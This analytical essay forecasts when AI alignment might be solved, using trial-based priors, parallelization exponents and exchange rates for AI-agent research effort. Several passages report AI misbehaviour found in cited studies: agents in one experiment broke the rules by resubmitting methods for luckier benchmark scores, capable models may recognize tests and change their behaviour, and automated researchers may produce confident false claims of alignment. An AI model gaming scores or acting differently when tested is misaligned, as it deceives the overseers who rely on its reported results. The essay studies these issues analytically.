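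Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2015 gave equal weight to calendar years and researcher-years. Ten years without a solution would have cut the weight on researcher-years from 50% to 20%. The forecaster's chance of a solution by 2035 would now be 40%, compared with 57% if they had kept the weights equal. Adding percentage increases as a third option with equal initial weight lowers the chance to 29%, which is where the calendar prior started. These results depend on starting in 2015, and an earlier start would reduce the weight on researcher-years even more.

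The forecast also changes a lot if the forecaster knows anything about the problem's difficulty. According to Sevilla and Erdil, their rule is safe once there are enough failures to outweigh earlier beliefs. For someone who expected alignment to be as hard as steam-engine safety, 3,170 failures are too few, because that expectation already implied an 86% chance of seeing that many. That person should put the chance of a solution by 2035 at 44%, or at 34% if they also started with a 20% chance that alignment is impossible.

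Even these lower figures are correct only if a future researcher-year is as good an attempt as a past one. In Wu's model, more work on a flawed approach never helps, so the next 18,000 researcher-years could add few new attempts if most of them extend methods that have already failed. Wu also models an entrepreneur who needs an investor's support to solve a problem. The entrepreneur stays with each approach too long and tries too few new ones. If grants have the same effect on alignment researchers, the number of distinct attempts will grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

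## Whether more researchers bring a solution sooner

A researcher-year works as a trial only if each added person adds a chance of success. Economists describe how far this holds with a parallelization exponent, λ (unrelated to the hazard λ in the time-invariant rule). If N people work on a problem for a year, their output is proportional to N^λ. Doubling the headcount then doubles output when λ is 1, raises it by 41% when λ is 1/2, and adds nothing when λ is 0.

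An effort-weighted prior can count N^λ trials in a year with N researchers. For the 604 researchers of 2025, that is 604 trials if λ is 1, about 25 if λ is 1/2, and one if λ is 0. Setting λ to 1 therefore counts researcher-years, setting it to 0 counts calendar years, and a forecaster can choose any value in between.

When headcount grows at a continuous rate g, the number of trials per year grows at λg. The scale-free prior with one virtual success puts the median at the moment when the total number of trials has doubled. After T years of steady growth,

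median remaining time = ln(2 − e^(−λgT))/(λg).

The table uses T = 25 and g = 0.19.

| λ | Trials in 2025 for each trial in 2005 | Median remaining time, growth continues | Chance within ten years, growth continues | Median remaining time, headcount stays at 604 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3.6 years | 85% | 5.2 years |
| 3/4 | 17 | 4.7 years | 77% | 6.8 years |
| 1/2 | 6.7 | 6.8 years | 64% | 9.5 years |
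| 1/4 | 2.6 | 11 years | 47% | 15 years |
| 0 | 1 | 25 years | 29% | 25 years |

Even if half of the benefit of extra people is wasted, the forecast is still much closer to the researcher-year forecast than to the calendar one. The last step, from λ = 1/4 to λ = 0, accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between 3.6 and 25 years.

While growth continues, λ and g affect the forecast only through their product. A field growing by 21% a year with λ = 1/2 gives the same forecast as one growing by 10% with λ = 1. If a forecaster counts the post-training teams at AI companies, and so puts growth at 43% a year, λ = 1/2 gives about the same forecast as 20% growth with λ = 1.

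The exponent matters even more to a forecaster who starts from a comparison such as steam-engine safety. Suppose that work took 20,000 researcher-years, spread evenly over 200 years, with 100 people working at any time. With λ = 1/2, that is 10 trials a year, or 2,000 in all. Alignment has had about 234 trials on the same scale. Its median remaining time is then 24 years with continued growth, compared with 11 years if λ is 1, because alignment research has been concentrated in a few years with many people working at once.

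### Duplicated work and declining ability

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between manufacturing and research. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more to what people know than one team would. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

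A calculation shows how duplication lowers λ. Suppose there are 600 ideas worth trying and each researcher independently picks one at random. Sixty researchers will try about 57 different ideas, and doubling their number nearly doubles the ideas tried. Six hundred researchers will try about 379, and doubling their number adds only 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. λ therefore depends on the number of researchers per promising idea, and it falls as a field grows unless new ideas appear just as fast.

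Real researchers read each other's work, which reduces duplication, though people at AI companies can't read what competitors keep private. A second attempt at the same idea can also be useful, since the first may have failed because of a mistake. Both effects are hard to quantify for alignment.

A second reason to expect a low λ is that the most able people may join first, so each later recruit adds less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this by adjusting research spending for wages, so that less able researchers, who earn less, count for less. A headcount such as McAleese's lacks this correction, so it needs a lower λ than a wage-adjusted measure of the same field.

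Alignment researchers may not have become less able, though. The field was obscure in its early years, so the first people to join were those who had heard of it and cared about it, not necessarily the most able. Applications to the training programme MATS have since grown much faster than the field, which lets organizations be more selective.

Researchers' inexperience matters only if the field's growth rate changes. If a field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, 44% of its members have been there for less than three years. That share stays the same as long as the growth rate does, so newcomers made up just as much of the field in 2015. Their inexperience therefore lowers past and future output by the same factor, which cancels out under a scale-free prior.

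λ could even exceed 1, if researchers make each other more productive. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Michael Kremer that considers this possibility, and say there is no consensus on the value. They use 1 as their benchmark and 3/4 as a check. They also expect λ to be lower over a short period than a long one, because a field that doubled in a single year would suffer far more from duplication and a shortage of talent than one that doubled gradually. Alignment, which takes three or four years to double, is somewhere in the middle.

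### Steps that take time

Some research steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that this is the main constraint on alignment. He imagines that the problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years, and 10,000 researchers would finish no sooner than 184.

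In this example nine-tenths of the work can be done in parallel, but the remaining tenth still determines when the whole is finished. Soares's examples of work that must be done serially are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to spend years alone reworking the basic concepts. He also says a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of work by an enormous field would not be enough. He thinks observing how AI systems behave is mostly parallel work, while developing a theory of minds or optimization is mostly serial.

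The numbers in the example are invented, and the field has already put in three times as many researcher-years as the example requires. Readers on the forum LessWrong also questioned the argument. One wrote that it assumes somebody can assign researchers to the right problems, when identifying those problems may depend on the results of parallel work. The same reader noted that the examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering goes much faster in wartime, when countries put far more people on it. Another commenter replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that a huge number of engineers could help once someone does.

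Someone else doubted that alignment needs a complete theory, and thought practical know-how might be enough if it stayed ahead of AI capabilities, with each generation of aligned systems helping to align the next. The serial theory would then be optional, but the generations of AI systems would still have to come one after another. A later question on the forum, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, accepts that theory is the bottleneck and asks for ways to split it up.

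No constant value of λ can represent a minimum time for solving the problem. If λ is above zero, the formula N^λ implies that a large enough field could finish in an afternoon. Trammell considers this implausible for research in general. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. He proposes instead that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that this limit rises as people invent better ways to divide and coordinate the work.

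For a forecaster, the effect sets an earliest possible date for a solution. Someone who is sure that ten years of consecutive steps remain should give a solution by 2035 no chance, regardless of the table's figures for λ. But Trammell also thinks that, historically, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any limit on using them. With only 604 people in the field, that could be true of alignment too, unless most of the remaining work is serial in Soares's sense.

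### Crowding and harder ideas

The exponent λ describes the effect of many people working at the same time. Returns also diminish as knowledge accumulates, because the easy discoveries come first. Economists represent this with a separate exponent, φ, the power to which existing knowledge is raised in the equation for producing new knowledge. If φ is low, a researcher-year in 2025 is less productive than one in 2005, even if the researcher works alone.

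A group of 604 people working for one year and a group of 302 working for two both put in 604 researcher-years. If λ is 1/2, the smaller group makes 41% more trials because it is less crowded. If λ is 1 and the only problem is that ideas get harder to find, the two groups achieve about the same amount.

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom and colleagues, who define research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

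| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| United States economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Survival with breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% to −10.1% |
| Survival with heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
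| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | −11.1% |

The ranges come from different ways of measuring the research. For the two diseases, for instance, counting publications gives the smaller fall and counting clinical trials gives the larger.

These results favour the calendar prior if progress on alignment resembles progress on chips. Suppose each 1% improvement in chips had the same unknown chance of making some new application possible. Then 1971 and 2014 would count as equal trials, even though 18 times as many researchers were working in 2014.

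However, steady growth is compatible with many values of λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find. They estimate that every 1% improvement in chips lowered research productivity by about 0.2%. With λ = 1/2, half of the decline would be due to crowding, and each 1% improvement would lower productivity by only 0.1%. Both versions fit the history of chips equally well, because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge grew together.

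The productivity of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first. Alignment could still be at that stage, with early interpretability work, for example, making later work faster. Nobody can check, because alignment has no measure of output comparable to the transistor count for chips.

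Trammell says the limits on parallel research have barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, for a fixed period. Every team would start with the same knowledge, so any shortfall in the larger teams' progress would come mainly from duplication and poor coordination. The result would apply to AI agents working on problems with a clear score, which alignment lacks.

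### Discoveries and resources

Cotton-Barratt collected historical data on whole fields to test his prediction that results grow with the logarithm of the resources used. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found in 1978 that scientific fields make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grow exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether a shortage of easy discoveries is the only cause. Manufacturing costs also tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

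If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, each calendar year brings the same amount of progress, which would make calendar years good trials for a mature field. But Cotton-Barratt points out that the theory behind the rule fails at the beginning and end of a field, and early returns may be higher. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relationship between the number of first-rate contributors and the total number of contributors in mature fields, and a square-root relationship in young ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors measures progress well, but the result for young fields is the closest thing here to an estimate for a field like alignment.

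If total alignment trials equal the square root of total researcher-years, doubling the trials takes four times the total effort. Under this rule, if the headcount grows 21% a year, the median remaining time is 7.3 years, close to the 6.8 years for λ = 1/2. If the headcount stays at 604, the square-root rule gives 16 years and λ = 1/2 gives 9.5. The estimates differ more in this case because a constant headcount stops crowding from getting worse but does not stop ideas from getting harder. The two rules are hard to distinguish using data from steadily growing fields, and the difference between them would matter most if alignment stopped growing.

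Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, make a much broader claim. They analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 with an index that uses citation patterns to measure how much structured knowledge they contain. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly. The same was true of 7.6 million patents and of separate disciplines, although the slope often changed after a major breakthrough.

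At least some of this result, which seems to strongly support counting calendar years, probably comes from how the index is defined. The index is the difference between two entropies, which measure how spread out the citations are. A network's entropy can't grow faster than the logarithm of its size, so when the number of papers grows exponentially, the index can hardly grow faster than linearly, whatever scientists discover. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the index is not yet widely accepted.

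### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures avoid the problem of measuring progress, because we can date when a conjecture was posed and, if someone settles it, when they did. Settling a conjecture is also more like the single event that an alignment forecast is about than improving chips or crops is.

If λ were 1 and the number of mathematicians kept growing, the yearly chance of resolving an open conjecture would rise over time. Bergal's data show no such trend, since a constant yearly chance fits them closely. Effort could still matter, because two effects could be roughly cancelling out. Growth in the number of mathematicians could be raising the chance, while the easier conjectures are resolved first, which lowers the average chance for those that remain.

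Kang and colleagues looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs had taken. This is what one would expect if extra mathematicians did not bring proofs sooner. But the sample contains only solved conjectures, so each proof of a very old conjecture adds a long duration to the data. If mathematicians became better at settling old problems, the average time to proof could therefore rise.

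*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* comes nearest to comparing effort with time. It uses world population, growing at about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Its data contain one hint that effort matters. The total number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year, while the number of conjectures grew by 2%. With a constant chance of proof, the two would eventually grow at the same rate. However, the data come from Wikipedia's list of conjectures, which may favour recently solved ones. The study concludes that the growth in mathematicians "essentially hides the true distribution", and that it can't reject a constant chance of 1% a year.

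It also gives a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. A constant chance of 1% a year produces that figure for the whole period from 1971 to 2024. When the study appeared in 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, so the chance of one in the remaining twelve was only 11%. Nobody had solved the problem by 2024, which is unsurprising given an 11% chance and would be only slightly surprising given 41%.

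Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a forward-looking test to avoid the bias towards solved problems. He compiled 206 open conjectures, with the years they were posed, from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems on 1 November 2022. He then used Laplace's rule, with a year as the trial, to calculate each conjecture's chance of being solved. Together these gave 90% ranges of 6 to 16 solutions within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten. Sempere says he will become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary domains if the actual number falls outside the 99% range. The essay still describes the experiment as in progress.

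The experiment counts years, not effort, but it could distinguish between the two if someone added data on the number of mathematicians. The scale-free calendar prior gives a conjecture that has been open for 50 years a 17% chance of being solved in the next ten. If effort has grown by 2% a year and λ is 1, the chance is 26%. For 206 conjectures of that age, the expected number of solutions is 34 when counting years and 53 when counting effort. The second figure is well above Sempere's ten-year range.

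Later checks will be harder to interpret, because AI systems have begun to do research mathematics. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models answered more than half. If there are more solutions than expected by 2032, the reason might be AI effort, which a count of mathematicians leaves out. The outcomes also aren't independent, since one new method could settle many conjectures.

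Nobody seems to have tested directly whether effort or elapsed time better predicts when people solve a problem. Such a study would need to compare problems of the same age that attracted different numbers of researchers. It would also need to account for researchers' preference for problems they think they can solve, because that preference would make effort look more useful than it is.

### Forecasting without knowing λ

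Without a measured value of λ, a forecaster has to spread belief over several values, which gives a different forecast from choosing one in the middle. With λ = 1/2 and continued growth, the chance that alignment is still unsolved after another 25 years is 8%. A forecaster who thinks λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should put that chance at 25%, nearly all of it from the possibility that λ is 0. The medians are similar, at about 7 and 8 years, so the forecasts differ mainly in the chance of a long wait. Davidson also spread his belief over several possibilities when forecasting AGI. In his central case, he gave calendar years and researcher-years initial weights of 30% each, with the rest on computing power and on AGI being impossible.

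The failures of 2016 to 2025 are slight evidence that λ is low, because they were more likely under low values. A forecaster who, at the end of 2015, gave equal weight to the five values in the table and correctly expected growth of 21% a year should now put 35% on λ = 0 and 8% on λ = 1. The chance of a solution by the end of 2035 is then 50%, compared with 60% if the weights had stayed equal.

This update depends on the scale-free prior. A forecaster who expected alignment to be about as hard as rocketry would have predicted failure up to 2025 at any value of λ, and so can learn almost nothing about λ from that failure.

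## Counting research done by AI systems

Every forecast so far has counted only people. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do research too, and a company with enough computing power can run thousands of them at once. If their work counts as attempts at alignment, the number of trials could rise much faster than the number of human researchers.

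### An exchange rate for agents

To add agents to an effort-weighted prior, a forecaster needs a conversion rate, w, the number of researcher-years that one agent-year is worth. An agent-year here means one agent running without a break for a year, or 8,760 hours. A researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so w = 1 would make an hour of an agent's work worth a little under a quarter of an hour of a researcher's.

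Suppose 10,000 agents join the 604 researchers at the start of 2026, and both numbers then stay constant. Each year adds 604 + 10,000w researcher-years to the 3,170 already spent. Under the scale-free prior with one virtual success,

median remaining time = 3,170/(604 + 10,000w).

The last column assumes instead that alignment is about as hard as steam-engine safety, with a median of 23,170 researcher-years still to go.

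| w | Researcher-years added each year | Median remaining time | Chance within one year | Median if as hard as steam-engine safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 604 | 5.2 years | 16% | 38 years |
| 0.01 | 704 | 4.5 years | 18% | 33 years |
| 0.05 | 1,104 | 2.9 years | 26% | 21 years |
| 0.1 | 1,604 | 2.0 years | 34% | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 5,604 | 0.6 years | 64% | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 10,604 | 0.3 years | 77% | 2.2 years |

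The agents contribute as much as the people once w reaches 0.06. At w = 0.5, agents and people together do as much work in seven months as the field did from 2001 to 2025. The forecast is this sensitive to w because the agents, like the post-training teams at AI companies, arrive late, so they add a lot to future effort and almost nothing to the past total.

A constant w is probably too cautious, since newer models should do better research. If w started at 0.05 and doubled every year, the median would be 1.9 years instead of 2.9. Failure would also be evidence about w. Someone who assigned equal probability to values of 0, 0.05 and 0.5, and then saw 10,000 agents work for a year without finding a solution, should lower the probability of 0.5 from 33% to 19%.

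The figure of 10,000 agents is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Those agents did all kinds of research and engineering. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development. If each safety agent used as much computing power as the others, about 3,600 of the 30,000 agents would have been working on safety. With 3,600 agents instead of 10,000, the median is 4.0 years at w = 0.05 and 1.3 years at w = 0.5.

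### Work that a benchmark can score

The best case for a high w comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

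Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's general ability.

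For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped on almost every fault when another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations.

The comparison included 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and supplied 30 ideas covering seven faults. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point.

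These numbers give rough estimates of w. Five agents worked for 6.4 hours, for a total of 32 agent-hours. If the best human idea took its author the full eight hours, an agent-hour was worth a quarter of a researcher-hour, and w is about 1.1. But finding the best idea required asking about four researchers per fault, and counting all their time raises w to about 4.7.

Either figure would make the remaining time very short, and both are probably too high even for this kind of work. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6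 hours. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have had stronger ideas.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those prices, agents are the cheaper source of effort if w is above 0.12, not counting the chips needed for experiments. Running 10,000 agents for a year would cost about $350 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

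In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the Opus model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to how a company might use automated researchers, but the score covers only the same ten faults.

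Anthropic announced the work in August under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The paper's current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because all ten faults already had benchmarks, and a benchmark only approximates how a model behaves in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a capable model may recognize a test and change its behaviour. A solution for superintelligent agents would have to work in situations that no current benchmark covers.

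The speed of the experiment also depended on quick tests. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test takes days instead of half an hour, an agent can try far fewer methods, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures.

### Work that needs judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the same model try to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. They then asked the original authors to grade the results as if reviewing for a top conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model's tabular input data no longer resemble its training data.

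Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to powerful chips and the open web. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as dealing with a software bug, extending a deadline and asking for clearer writing.

The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

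Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But they found little to defend, apart from some minor findings that interested them. These results suggest a w close to zero for Opus 4.8 if a trial means a complete attempt at an open research question, but w is higher if a trial includes the engineering a researcher would otherwise have to do.

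The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people had already chosen the faults and built the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide what would count as progress. Giving the agents a human starting idea made no difference to their scores, which suggests they needed little guidance once the target was fixed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines the earlier step of creating the benchmark and finds that people still play a pivotal role in it, particularly in forming the ideas.

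More recent evidence concerns AI development as a whole. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the speed-up could come from additional staff and chips.

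If 10,000 agents doubled the output of the 604 alignment researchers, w would be 0.06 and the median remaining time would be 2.6 years. But agents that double the output of AI development would not necessarily double that of alignment research, because automation may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this possibility among the things nobody has good data on.

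### Human review as the limit

An exchange rate (w) measured on a few agents will not hold for thousands if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. If engineering takes up half of a researcher's time and agents can do all of it instantly, the researcher's output doubles, however many agents there are. Across the whole field, that adds at most 604 researcher-years a year, so w is at most 0.06 with 10,000 agents and 0.006 with 100,000.

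The limit is much looser if judgement takes only a small part of the time. If agents could do nine-tenths of the work, output would rise tenfold and the median remaining time would fall to about six months. The last tenth would then limit any further gains, a pattern known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that code review by people has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

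Reviewing research takes longer than reviewing code. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because an expert needed days to grade each one. If 10,000 agents each finished a paper every six days, they would write about 600,000 a year. At two days per paper and 230 working days a year, reading them would take about 5,300 researcher-years, nearly nine times what the present field works in a year.

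AI reviewers could discard most of the papers first, but nobody knows how well they would do this. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviews raised many of the authors' objections but gave serious and trivial faults similar weight. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study could not test whether an AI reviewer would recognize a good one.

This is the main reason w differs so much between tasks. When a benchmark can score the work, almost no reviewer time is needed, so extra agents keep adding scored attempts. They mostly lengthen the review queue when only an expert can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

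### Correlated trials

Multiplying the number of agents by w also assumes that the attempts are independent, but thousands of agents may be copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem. A thousand independent attempts then have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that all the agents share a mistaken assumption that makes success impossible, and that otherwise each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance. A single attempt still has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall, but a thousand attempts have only a 10% chance, the same as 105 independent attempts would have. A million more attempts would add practically nothing.

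Both experiments show signs of this. Although Chen and colleagues' agents could propose almost any training method, 98% of their proposals for addressing sycophancy trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used the same general technique. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly every failure recurred, so using models from several companies may not restore much independence.

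The similarity between attempts did little harm on the benchmark tasks. The variety of methods the agents tried had no clear relation to their scores, perhaps because one familiar method was good enough and only needed adjusting. Correlation between attempts should matter more for a problem where the familiar methods all fail. Cheating also produced some worthless trials. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 broke the rules, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

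Human researchers also follow each other, so a forecaster should discount the agents only to the extent that they are more alike than human researchers are. The agents were not clearly less original. A language model rated the novelty of the winning agent method for sycophancy at 39 out of 100 and that of the human ideas at 36. For power seeking, the ratings were 42 and 41. When two further agents had to propose something more novel, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. In the open-ended conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

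Shared errors can also hide failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers may therefore make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The result would be a confident but false claim that a system is aligned. Having agents check each other may not be enough. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested agent teams on other kinds of work in *Aligning AI Teams*. They found that agents were less likely to look for system-wide safety failures in a team than alone, and that mutual criticism did not reliably correct this.

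Trial-based forecasts assume that each trial either solves the problem or visibly fails, so they don't account for unnoticed errors. If a failed trial were mistaken for a success, the count would end with the problem still unsolved. A high w brings forward the date of a claimed solution as well as a real one.

### Computing power as a trial

A forecaster could avoid valuing agents by counting computing power (compute) instead. Davidson did this for AGI, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure.

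Davidson still needed an exchange rate between compute and people. He defined X as the number of doublings of compute that give the same chance of AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. To estimate X, he used an OpenAI analysis showing that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score in image recognition 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. If total researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled about once in that time, so X is about 5.5. Davidson thinks this may be too low because researchers also contribute in other ways.

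The chance of AGI by 2036 depends heavily on the choice of X. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 for calendar years and the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, the chance is 13% when X is 1, 7.0% when it is 5 and 4.4% when it is 10. If the run costs $100 billion, these figures rise to 22%, 13% and 8.1%. Davidson's overall central estimate with compute trials was 15%, compared with 8% for researcher-years and 4% for calendar years, though part of the difference comes from using a later start time for some of the compute models.

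Counting every unit of compute equally as a trial would create the same problem for alignment as counting papers or dollars that way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used for alignment had always grown that fast and continued to, about 60% of the total so far would date from the last year, and the scale-free prior would give a median remaining time of nine months.

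Davidson's exchange rate makes the forecast much less extreme. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 1.3 doublings of compute. With X = 5.5, these are equivalent to 0.24 of a doubling in total researcher-years, or growth of 18% a year. That gives a median of 4.2 years, not far from the 3.6 years for a headcount growing by 21%. But X = 5.5 comes from image recognition, and calculating an equivalent for alignment would require a measure of how much compute a better alignment method saves.

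To count alignment research by compute, a forecaster would also need to know how much compute goes to the problem each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total compute used by five leading developers, including what they use to serve customers. Anthropic reports that safety used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, but this figure covers only one company for one week. To combine the two figures, a forecaster would need to know how much of the total goes to research and development, and how much of safety compute goes to alignment. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of spending on AI research and development, which would help show how far chips are replacing people.

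Even complete compute figures would leave out part of the effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Theoretical work such as agent foundations needs little compute, so years of failure there would count as almost no evidence if compute were the only measure. Compute would work better as a second input alongside researcher-years than as a replacement. To avoid double counting, a forecaster who already counts agents at some value of w should add only the compute their experiments use, not the compute that runs the agents.
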